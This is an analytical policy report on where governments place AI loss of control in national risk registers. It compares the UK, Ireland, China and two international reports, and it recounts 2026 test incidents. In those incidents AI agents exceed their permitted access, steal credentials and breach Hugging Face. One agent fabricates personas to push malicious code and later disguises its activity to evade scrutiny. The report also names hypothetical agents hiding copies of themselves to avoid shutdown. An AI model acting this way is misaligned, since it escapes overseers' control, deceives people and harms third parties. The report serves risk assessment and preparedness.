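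Ministers were paying more attention to other problems at the time. On 25 February, the day Jarvis gave his answer, Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that international discussion had moved from abstract, long-term questions towards harms people were already experiencing, such as risks to children. He called this shift very helpful (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

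### What is public about the AI risk register

The science department set up a team called the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 and introduced the AI risk register the same year. The register lists individual AI risks that could affect national security, the economy or society, and helps the government track them and reduce their likelihood and impact (Clark, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The team also finds an owner in government for each risk, while the science department handles measures that cut across departments (Bhatti, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

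Some of the information may come from officials who use AI in their work. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a log of their AI risks and share it with the central team.

Much less is known about what the register contains. In early 2024 an MP asked how many risks it held. The department didn't give a number but said it would publish the register from spring 2024, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers. By December, the Labour government elected that July was only considering how to engage the public on AI risks, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2024). No public version of the register seems to have appeared since.

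People outside government therefore know that the loss-of-control scenarios exist, but not what happens in them, who owns them, or whether officials have scored them and, if so, on the same scales as the national register. Officials could copy a scenario into the register fairly easily if they had already scored it on those scales, but a scenario that is only a short description would need much more work.

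It is also unclear who keeps the register now. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet on the reorganisation, says that AI strategy and the AI Security Institute were moving to the Cabinet Office, but doesn't mention the AI risk register. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that the business department took AI investment and infrastructure and the culture department took cyber security. That September, ministers admitted that a few policy areas still had not been assigned to a department.

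If the AI risk register moved to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy, the Cabinet Office now runs both that register and the National Risk Register. That would make it easier to compare the two and move scenarios between them.

### What the government did in autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at several organisations, including the AI Security Institute, took serious actions that their operators had not intended. Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September, in *Artificial intelligence update*, that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a government capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He didn't say how the money would be divided.

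On 12 October, the government announced further plans in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It said it would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, explicitly including loss of control. It also promised to examine how organisations could report near misses, and said that the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

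The bill covers essential services, which also feature in many of the register's scenarios. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it will require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If a hospital's own AI agent deleted patient records while trying to free up storage, this duty might not apply, because the incident would not be an attack in the ordinary sense. Rules written with loss of control in mind could cover such incidents.

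However, the government has promised only to consider such rules, and it wants to settle the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the companies affected. When the prime minister's office described the bill on 30 November, it announced an amendment about government services but didn't mention one about loss of control.

#### MI5's new centre

Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre on 13 October. The centre's staff include specialists on loan from the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the National Crime Agency, according to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026). McCallum wants it to give the government a single assessment instead of a separate one from each department. MI5 already has similar centres for terrorism and state threats.

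The centre could improve the scores for malicious threats, because officials need to know whether terrorists or hostile states want to use AI and are able to. Most of McCallum's examples were malicious threats. He said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to plan attacks, and that his greatest worry was its potential use in biological weapons.

But McCallum also said that people have no experience of facing an actor that can out-think them, which suggests that he sees AI as more than a tool. He had already warned of autonomous systems that might evade human control. A member of the House of Lords quoted that warning in January 2026, according to Westminster Brief. MI5's usual sources would be less useful against such systems, because an informer who can reveal a terrorist group's plans can't reveal how an AI agent will behave when its instructions conflict.

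#### Undefined thresholds

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, names loss of control among the risks that could outpace the UK's ability to manage them. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The first is that the government has not defined which harms are acceptable or set thresholds for risk.

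The thresholds in the National Risk Register measure harm but don't specify how much risk to accept, so they don't fill this gap. If officials gave a catastrophic loss of control a 1% chance over five years, they could place it on the chart, but they would still have no basis for deciding whether a company could release a model that raised the chance to 2%.

Another of the ten gaps is that developers have no general duty to report AI incidents, which would make the 1% harder to estimate. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that developers will disclose incidents. If companies reported only half of them, an official who relied on those reports would underestimate how often AI agents get out of control.

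On 30 November the prime minister went further than the committee, saying that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, which he called a dangerous tipping point. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Nine months earlier, his AI minister had welcomed the move away from long-term questions.

### The case for treating AI as a chronic risk

Most of the harms in the government's AI chapter fit the definition of a chronic risk well. Job losses, biased decisions and disinformation build up over years. An emergency response team can't do much about them, and retraining and regulation are more useful.

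Keeping AI out of the register also avoids counting the same event twice. If hackers use AI to shut down a water company, the result is a cyber attack on water infrastructure, which already has an entry. A general entry for AI would overlap with this one and many others, and no single scenario could represent them all.

A further argument, which applies to loss of control in particular, is that an official would have to rely heavily on judgement to give its likelihood as a percentage, and the Chronic Risks Analysis does not require one. The House of Lords Library notes that experts have identified theoretical ways in which loss of control could happen, but that its likelihood and impact are uncertain. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, likewise describes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are and how likely they are.

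Making companies follow existing security practices may also be a better use of money than rehearsing for an escape. Narayan told Parliament in September that these practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents. But the country still needs to be able to respond to incidents that these measures fail to prevent.

Policy is also where the UK has done least. As Rough points out, the government has not introduced the binding rules that Labour promised in 2024 for the most powerful models. Classing AI as a chronic risk is a weaker defence while the main policy response to the most advanced systems is missing.

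### The case against

Ministers are now paying for a capability to respond to AI agent incidents, which is the best evidence that some AI risks are acute. The Cabinet Office warned in October that a major incident of this kind could unfold faster and spread more widely than those governments are designed to handle, and would require new expertise. This weakens the argument that existing plans for power cuts and data losses are enough. A generator can keep a hospital running, but responders would still have to find and stop the agent that caused the power cut.

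The government could also place AI in both categories. It already covers several subjects in both documents, with the long-term trend in the Chronic Risks Analysis and sudden events in the register.

| Subject in the Chronic Risks Analysis | Related entry in the register |
|---|---|
| Changes in the nature of terrorism | Explosive devices in public spaces |
| Changes in cyber security threats | Cyber attack on water infrastructure |
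| State threats | Deliberate disruption of UK space systems |
| Animal diseases | Foot and mouth disease |
| Use and capability of AI | None specific to AI |

The register includes foot and mouth disease even though animal disease in general is a long-term problem. Similarly, AI could remain a chronic risk while a sudden loss of control had its own entry. If that entry covered only incidents in which nobody had directed the AI system to do harm, it would overlap much less with the existing cyber attack entries than a general AI entry would.

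The government added digital resilience failure to the risk register although it was very unsure how likely such a failure was. It could also add loss of control of AI, and either publish a similarly wide likelihood range or describe the scenario without a score, as it does for an attack on a NATO ally.

The Chronic Risks Analysis may also be updated too slowly for AI. Officials can update their assessment of an acute risk whenever the evidence changes, but the government calls the analysis a snapshot and plans to publish the next one before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. The AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have grown about tenfold in the 17 months after the analysis appeared in July 2025.

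People who use the public documents would learn nothing from them about loss of control over AI. A water company can read about hackers in the National Risk Register and about AI-assisted hacking in the Chronic Risks Analysis, but it would need the AI risk register to find out what the government thinks might happen if an AI agent got out of control.

These arguments support keeping AI in general as a chronic risk and adding a separate acute entry for loss of control. Officials may have unpublished reasons for leaving out loss of control, such as judging it too unlikely in the next few years. They may also have included it in the classified National Security Risk Assessment, since the public register omits some sensitive risks. But when an MP asked about the register in February, Jarvis pointed to the science department's list and did not mention the classified assessment.

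## Where other governments and international bodies have placed artificial intelligence

Officials outside the UK have included AI in lists of national risks, emergency plans and cyber security assessments, and international groups of experts have classified its risks in their own ways. The comparison below mainly covers Ireland, China and two international reports. It leaves out US guidance for infrastructure operators and the treatment of AI in the Swiss, Dutch and EU assessments, so the sample is too small to show what most governments do.

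### Three categories in the International AI Safety Report

Governments that attended the first AI Safety Summit started the series to which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) belongs. More than 100 independent experts worked on the 2026 edition, including a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They divide the emerging risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

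- malicious use, such as fraud, manipulation, cyber attacks and help with biological or chemical weapons
- malfunctions, which include both unreliable systems and loss of control
- systemic risks, meaning the effects of widespread use on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions

These categories are close to the UK's. Malicious use corresponds to threats, malfunctions to hazards, and systemic risks mostly to chronic risks. However, the UK government treats intent and speed as separate questions, while the experts use a single list.

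In the experts' definition, loss of control leaves "no clear path to regaining control", which separates it from ordinary unreliability. If a hospital's AI agent deleted patient records and staff then switched it off, that would be a reliability failure, however serious. It would be a loss of control if the agent had copied itself to other computers and nobody knew how to stop it.

The report gives loss of control no likelihood score and describes its likelihood, nature and timing as uncertain. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its summary that some experts call the scenario implausible while others consider it likely enough to matter. Averaging such opinions wouldn't help much. If half of a panel put the chance at 0.1% and the other half at 20%, the average would be about 10%, which nobody on the panel believes. That average would score 4 on the UK scale,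 and readers wouldn't see the disagreement unless officials also published the range.

The experts also concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. Their evidence was published before December 2025, so it did not cover the AI agent incidents of summer 2026. They had already warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in evaluations, which could hide dangerous capabilities. An official who gave loss of control a low score because models had passed their tests would need to allow for the chance that the tests had missed such capabilities.

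The term "systemic risk" means different things in different documents. In the EU's AI Act, as the experts point out, it refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose models, and not specifically to the effects of widespread use. A big enough loss of control could therefore count as a malfunction in the report and a systemic risk in EU law.

### Loss of control as a catastrophic risk

A second international report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), groups AI risks mainly by their effects. It has co-leads from Beijing and Cambridge and contributors from companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. It does not represent any country's position, so it isn't evidence of how the Chinese government classifies AI.

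The report has five groups of risks: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, effects on society and how people think, and "catastrophic and existential risks". Loss of control over highly autonomous systems is in the last group, along with deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Risks in this group can arise with or without intent. A system might replicate itself without anyone wanting it to, and someone could deliberately pass on dangerous capabilities.

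Grouping by effect is practical because planners can list an AI system without first deciding whether it can be malicious. The disadvantage is that the group is for the worst outcomes. An AI agent that escaped its operators' control and disrupted one city's buses for a day would probably belong under critical systems, if anywhere, even though it might have escaped in the same way as one that did far more damage. Officials who wanted to learn from small incidents would have to look in more than one place.

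The World Internet Conference considers the first three groups the most pressing, because they have already caused considerable harm. It says the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks are poorly understood and recommends assessing them in advance. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before releasing a system, set thresholds, and keep the ability to take over, restore an earlier version or shut the system down.

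It also assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Such arrangements matter for scoring because near misses could be some of the best evidence about a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet.

Some researchers treat how to assess loss of control as an unsolved scientific problem. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives it a separate heading among its priorities for risk assessment. Officials who want a percentage likelihood may therefore have to produce one before researchers agree on how to estimate it.

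### Ireland's two national risk assessments

The Irish government has two documents called the National Risk Assessment. According to the OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, the department of the Taoiseach (the prime minister) produces a broad list of strategic risks almost every year, while the defence department leads a three-year assessment of possible national emergencies.

The Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024) names 24 strategic risks, including "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies". The other four technological risks are energy security, digital exclusion, cybersecurity and data, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The published list has no scores and doesn't mention loss of control. It includes both slow problems, such as housing and demographic change, and sudden ones, such as extreme weather, so AI's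 inclusion doesn't show whether officials regard it as a possible emergency.

The previous year's edition covered the effect of AI on jobs and its possible use to create conspiracy theories that could cause political instability, according to Ní Aodha in *AI could displace jobs and undermine social cohesion, report warns*. The effect on jobs is a slow trend, while the conspiracy theories would mainly come from people who want to cause trouble.

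The defence department's assessment is closer to the UK register. Expert groups place familiar risks on a chart of impact and probability. The four most important risks in the edition published in March 2024 were a pandemic, a cyber attack, infections resistant to antibiotics and similar drugs, and disruption to critical supply chains. AI was not among these four.

Ireland also has a procedure for moving a risk from one kind of list to another. The defence department checks the strategic list for risks that could become national emergencies. Departments can then recommend fully assessing an emerging risk, monitoring it or dropping it. By contrast, the UK's public documents don't explain how a loss-of-control scenario could move from the government's AI risk register to the national one.

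The OECD nevertheless found two weaknesses that could matter for AI. One is that each expert group looks for emerging risks within its own specialism, so all of them could miss a risk that cuts across several fields. For example, an energy group might consider AI in power stations and a health group might consider AI in hospitals, but neither might consider an AI agent that spreads from one to the other.

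The other weakness is the definition of an emerging risk as one that is not yet ready for a full assessment but is likely to appear in the medium to long term. The OECD objected that this confuses "emerging" with "delayed", and that officials could miss a risk by deciding it is too early to assess it. For example, an AI capability that looks several years away at the start of a three-year cycle could be in use before the cycle ends.

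### AI in Ireland's cyber assessments

The *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* (2025) from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre covers AI in more detail. It identifies three systemic cyber risks: geopolitics, evolving technology and supply chains. AI comes under evolving technology, together with quantum computing. "Systemic" has yet another meaning here: disruption that spreads from one critical service to others.

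The centre describes AI as both a target for attackers and a tool they can use to write convincing messages and make deepfakes. Its three examples of what could go wrong in Ireland are all malicious attacks: corrupting the data used by a traffic management system, manipulating AI-controlled sensors at a water treatment plant, and tricking a public body's AI model into disclosing sensitive information.

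The assessment distinguishes between intentional acts, such as ransomware, and unintentional ones, such as human error and system failure. It includes the CrowdStrike outage as an example of depending too much on one supplier. But NCSC Ireland concluded that cyber attacks were the greatest systemic risk to critical infrastructure, and the scores it published for each sector are for a successful attack, so a water outage caused by a faulty AI agent has no published score. For water, it raised the likelihood of a successful attack from "unlikely" (20–35%) to "real possibility" (36–55%) and kept the impact at moderate.

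Readers also can't easily tell how much AI affected the scores that do exist. As in the UK register, AI may have influenced several of them, but the centre attributes each sector's score to factors such as dependence on digital systems, global supply chains and political tension, without mentioning AI by name.

Scoring loss of control on the existing Irish scale wouldn't be very informative either, because the lowest likelihood band covers everything under 20%. A loss of control with a 0.1% chance and one with a 15% chance would both be "highly unlikely", while the UK scale would put them three bands apart.

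#### AI agents in public bodies

NCSC Ireland followed this with a separate assessment for public bodies that use AI. Its *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) lists nine main types of threat, most of them ways to attack an AI system or steal from it. It doesn't score their likelihood or name loss of control.

The closest of the nine is "excessive agency", which means an AI agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. For instance, a tax authority's agent might need to read tax returns but not issue refunds. The assessment mostly treats this as a weakness an attacker could exploit. In one scenario, a criminal takes over a tax authority's agents and makes them pay fraudulent refunds on a large scale.

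Yet one of its case studies has no attacker. In 2025 the developers of an AI agent reported that it had got out of its restricted test environment and started mining cryptocurrency without being told to. They discovered this from unusual network traffic. The centre concluded that agents can act outside their assigned objectives. The incident increased computing costs and was far too small for a national register, but a loss-of-control entry would have to cover the same kind of event on a larger scale.

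The assessment's other examples show a similar imbalance. Its case studies include ordinary failures, such as a property company's pricing model that led to losses of about $300 million when the market changed. But four of its five invented scenarios involve a hostile state, a criminal, a spy or a disgruntled employee. This is understandable in a document about cyber security, but a public body that rehearsed only these scenarios would get little practice at dealing with an AI agent that went wrong by itself.

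Limiting an AI agent's permissions would help against both malicious use and accidents. If a tax office's agent can't issue refunds, a criminal can't use it to steal money and it can't pay the wrong people by mistake.

### China's national emergency plan

China's leadership issued a new national emergency plan in February 2025, replacing one from 2005. According to Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, the plan divides emergencies into four classes: natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and "social safety" incidents, which include crime and terrorism. It is not a risk register and doesn't estimate how likely emergencies are.

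AI isn't listed in any of the four. It appears only in a later passage on monitoring, in the full text printed by Zhengzhou Daily (2025), which requires local governments and departments to watch for early signs of trouble in many areas, including the weather, infectious diseases, unusual financial activity, data security and AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the duty to monitor AI could cover accidents as well as attacks. The plan doesn't define this duty further or mention loss of control.

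An AI emergency would still have to go into one of the four classes. The most likely is accidents, because that class includes failures of public facilities and equipment as well as cyber, data and information security incidents. A payment network outage caused by an AI agent could fit there without any change to the plan.

Unlike the UK's approach, the plan classes cyber security incidents as accidents, with no exception for deliberate attacks. A hacking attack might also count as a crime and so belong to the fourth class, and the plan acknowledges that the classes often overlap. But the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission's office coordinates the response to cyber incidents in general. If an AI agent caused one, officials could presumably put that office in charge before anyone knew whether the agent had malfunctioned or a hacker had taken it over.

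Under the plan, officials should also raise the level of response decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous. This could help if people lost control of an AI system, although detailed instructions for each kind of emergency are in separate plans. China also has a separate AI safety framework. Jiang (2025) reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that the version released in September 2025 moved from a fixed list of risks towards managing risks throughout an AI system's life.

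### Attackers' tool, accident, slow trend or separate risk?

In the government documents compared here, AI appears most clearly as a tool or target for attackers, especially in Ireland's cyber assessments. Ireland's strategic list comes closest to treating AI as a separate risk, but it groups AI with other technologies in one entry. The documents cover accidents less, and slow effects on jobs and society appear mainly in the broader documents.

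US intelligence agencies consider leadership in AI and chip manufacturing central to national security, according to BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, a commentary on the agencies' yearly report. On this view, one danger is falling behind other countries, which is a strategic problem rather than an emergency that responders could rehearse.

An example shows the differences. Suppose an AI agent that runs a region's water pumps misreads a sensor and shuts them down, and engineers regain control the next day. The international experts would call this a reliability failure. In Ireland's 2025 cyber assessment, it would be an unintentional act, with no score. In China, it would probably be an accident. In the UK, it would fit the entry for water infrastructure failure.

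If the agent then kept restarting itself on other computers and nobody could stop it, the international experts would call it a loss of control. Ireland's cyber assessments, China's emergency plan and the UK's public register have no specific category for that, although all three governments could respond to the loss of water. The two international reports name the scenario but leave the planning to governments.

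| Document | Where AI appears | Score for AI | Is loss of control named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks | None | Yes, under malfunctions |
| World Internet Conference, 2026 | Five groups, mainly by effect | Priorities for response | Yes, under catastrophic and existential risks |
| Government of Ireland, 2024 strategic list | Technological risks | None in the published list | Not in the published list |
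| NCSC Ireland, 2025 cyber assessment | Evolving technology | None for AI; scores are for attacks on each sector | No |
| NCSC Ireland, 2026 AI assessment | Threats to public bodies' AI systems | None | No; "excessive agency" is closest |
| China's emergency plan, 2025 | List of areas to monitor | None | No |

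## Whether loss of control is a hazard or a threat

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible and had broken in during a test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he strongly believed OpenAI had not acted maliciously.

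An event like this is hard to place in a register that sorts risks by intent. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to harm Hugging Face, so it was an accident for OpenAI, but Hugging Face still experienced an intrusion involving stolen credentials and an attacker moving between systems.

### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. Some of the test tasks may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck gained internet access they weren't supposed to have, shared what they found with each other, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack over six days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and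 the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and says that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience that month when it ran a hacking exercise with agents 122 times, with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A volunteer who maintained the project refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

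Four more incidents came to light at Anthropic, another large AI developer. Its models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

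These were all tests, and several were badly set up, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. But they show that an agent can cause an intrusion nobody ordered.

### What counts as loss of control

Whether the incidents were losses of control depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report* counts an incident as loss of control only if there is no clear path to regaining control. AISI stopped all its runs within about an hour of the alert, so its incident wouldn't qualify. In October, the Cabinet Office described the risk more loosely, as autonomous systems evading human oversight. OpenAI's agents arguably did that for weeks. They began leaving each other unauthorised messages on 12 May, and the company didn't connect their activity to Hugging Face until 20 July.

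*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control, based on a comparison of 12 scenarios from the research literature by how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but falls below the economic threshold for a national-level event in the US Strategic National Risk Assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. The 2026 incidents were presumably deviations. A national register would mainly cover bounded loss of control, because deviations are too small to include and no emergency plan would help after extinction.

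The degree of harm doesn't show how control was lost, which is what matters for telling threats from hazards. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, reviewed the distinctions that researchers draw. A system may actively undermine control, or people may simply stop exercising it. The loss may be intended or not, with or without human help, and it may happen at once or over years. For a register, these reduce to four main forms, which could all affect the same water company:

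- An accident in a deployed agent. The agent that runs the pumps misreads an instruction and keeps reversing the engineers' corrections.
- A system pursuing goals of its own. The agent treats being switched off as an obstacle to its task and hides copies of itself.
- A system that a person deliberately releases or misdirects. An extremist gives an agent hacking tools and tells it to spread.
- A gradual handover of decisions. Over ten years the company leaves more and more to AI, until nobody on its staff can run the network by hand.

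The 2026 incidents fall between the first two. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the assigned exercise, but the models pursued that exercise in ways their operators would have forbidden. At OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting credentials for the group.

### Applying a register's tests

The four forms give different answers to the questions that separate threats from hazards, and sudden risks from gradual ones.

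| Test | Accident in a deployed agent | System pursuing its own goals | Person releases or misdirects a system | Gradual handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person intend harm? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Does the source adapt to defences? | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Not as an attacker would |
| Is there a record? | Many small failures | A few cases, mostly in tests | AI-assisted attacks | Partial parallels |
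| How fast does the risk change? | Within months | Within months | Within months | Over years |
| Is it sudden? | Usually | Yes, perhaps after a hidden build-up | Usually | No, though it could end in a sudden crisis |
| Closest UK category | Hazard | Disputed | Threat | Chronic risk |

#### Intent, and whose

Only the extremist's agent meets the UK's definition of a malicious risk, because it is the only case in which a human intends the harm. OpenAI and AISI took risks by running capable models with reduced safeguards, but neither intended harm.

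It can be hard to say whose intent counts. Suppose an extremist tells an AI agent to disable one company's billing system, and the agent also shuts down a hospital because the hospital and the company share a supplier. The extremist intended to attack the company but not the hospital. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, expects the legal questions after such incidents to depend on how organisations establish authority, attribution and accountability.

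*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) presents a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database of 1,725 descriptions of AI risks, drawn from 74 existing frameworks. The database records separately whether each description attributes the risk to a human or an AI, and whether the harm is intentional. A risk can therefore be classified as both caused by an AI and intentional, which the UK definition doesn't allow for.

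The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines "intentional" as "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", which doesn't require malice. If an agent cut off a hospital's electricity to keep its own computers running, and had predicted that the hospital would go dark, the harm would count as intentional in the database. It would not count as malicious in a register, because no person wanted it.

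*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the study updated in 2025, lists the combinations for each kind of risk. The table pairs the four forms of loss of control with the closest kinds of risk.

| Form | Closest kind of risk in the database | Most common description | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident in a deployed agent | Lack of capability or robustness | AI, unintentional | 48% |
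| System pursuing its own goals | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | AI, intentional | 49% |
| Person releases or misdirects a system | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Human, intentional | 75% |
| Gradual handover | Loss of human agency and autonomy | Cause and intent both unclear or mixed | 32% |

The most common description differs from form to form, which is a good reason not to give loss of control a single label. The percentages show how people describe these risks, not how likely the risks are. The writers often disagree or leave things out, and more than a third of the descriptions of AI pursuing its own goals didn't make the intent clear.

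About 23% of the risks in the whole database came from intentional human actions, which roughly correspond to threats. About 32% came from unintentional actions by humans or AIs, which roughly correspond to hazards. Another 8% to 10% came from intentional actions by AIs, and a register has no obvious place for those. Most of the rest were ambiguous.

The OpenAI incident would probably belong to the AI-and-intentional group. The agents broke in because they expected it to help with their task, and one described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". The database would also class the event as pre-deployment, since the model most responsible was never meant for release. Fewer than 2% of the risks in the 2025 version combine all three features, so existing frameworks had barely covered this kind of event before it happened.

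The database has weaknesses as a guide for officials. Slattery and colleagues haven't tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way. They also accept that many risks come from people and AI systems interacting, so attributing a risk to one or the other is a simplification.

#### Whether the source adapts

After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the agents' messages. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet, whereas a hazard such as a burst pipe doesn't adapt to attempts to fix it. But the security team didn't yet understand what it was dealing with, so the agents hadn't overcome a determined defence.

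AISI saw something similar on a smaller scale. When someone publicly challenged the code its agent submitted, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

These agents could therefore cause the same problem for a risk assessment as the attackers Brown and Cox described, because blocking their most likely route may only send them to another. In a simple accident, a faulty agent might send the same wrong command a thousand times, but it wouldn't look for a way past a locked valve. In a gradual handover, nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, but the safeguards can still weaken. For example, a rule that a person must approve every AI decision achieves little if that person approves 500 a day without reading them.

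#### What the record shows

The record of incidents is growing but is hard to turn into a likelihood. The first three incidents at Anthropic involved six test runs, found in a search of about 141,000 runs in which a model might have reached the internet, or roughly 1 in 23,500. At AISI the rate was 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times higher, presumably because it tested very capable models on hard tasks and gave them internet access. Neither rate is much help in estimating the likelihood for an agent that schedules repairs for a water company.

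Officials would also have to decide what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, lists the Hugging Face attack as a single incident, although hundreds of agents took part. That seems the better count, because the agents used the same few models and passed each other instructions. Treating them as 700 independent failures would greatly exaggerate how often such attacks begin.

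Some incidents may never be recorded. Anthropic missed its January case in the first search and later scanned about 481 million transcripts for others. A company with less money or interest might not look at all. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister in a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate.

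#### How quickly the risk changes

One new model can change the risk considerably. When Anthropic simulated part of its most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated. The risk can also rise quickly. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to soon match its own models' abilities.

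To estimate the chance of an AI accident in 2031, an official would have to guess how models that nobody has built yet will behave. The UK's two-year period for threats would therefore suit the first three forms better, whether officials call them hazards or threats.

#### Sudden or gradual

According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), early writing on loss of control treated it as a threshold that a powerful enough system either crosses or doesn't. More recent work also covers slow drift and dependence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes gradual loss as the most likely kind.

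Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classified sudden and gradual loss of control separately. Sudden loss involves a single capable AI and a fairly direct path to disaster. Gradual loss involves many systems, no intent and intertwined causes. The OpenAI incident doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the attack took only days but hundreds of agents carried it out, after nearly two months of preparation that went unnoticed or was misunderstood.

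A slow trend can also end in an emergency. Chin's example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices fell and recovered within half an hour and almost $1 trillion in value briefly disappeared. The move to automated trading that made the crash possible had taken years. The register could therefore cover the crash even if the trend counts as a chronic risk.

### The case for calling it a hazard

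The simplest argument for calling loss of control a hazard is that no person intends the harm. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) discusses loss of control as part of a wider problem of unintended AI failures and recommends emergency plans for it, like those a government would have for other accidents. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, called the OpenAI incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

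The accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory, which is already in the register, is a close parallel to loss of control of AI. Officials class the release as a hazard because nobody intended it, even though an escaped virus can spread by itself and evolve to evade a vaccine. On this view, an AI agent's escape from a test is much the same, and the remedy is to improve the laboratories.

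Classifying loss of control as a hazard would also have a practical advantage. The government publishes most hazards individually but groups or withholds many threats, so a hospital could probably read what to prepare for.

One objection is that the comparison with a virus understates the problem, because a virus changes through random mutation and can't read the government's response plan. OpenAI's agents got round a specific obstacle within days, and a more capable system might do so in minutes.

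Another objection is that Anthropic changed its mind about its own incidents. In July it said they were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, but it withdrew this after a fuller investigation. It concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them carry on. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Disconnecting the model from the internet would have prevented the harm but left it just as reckless.

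This shows that officials couldn't score the risk as they would a worn valve. Barrett and colleagues point out that traditional hazard analysis works best when somebody can trace a failure to a broken part. An AI agent may cause harm while every part works as its designers intended. The hazard label could still be right, since a product with a dangerous design fault is still a hazard.

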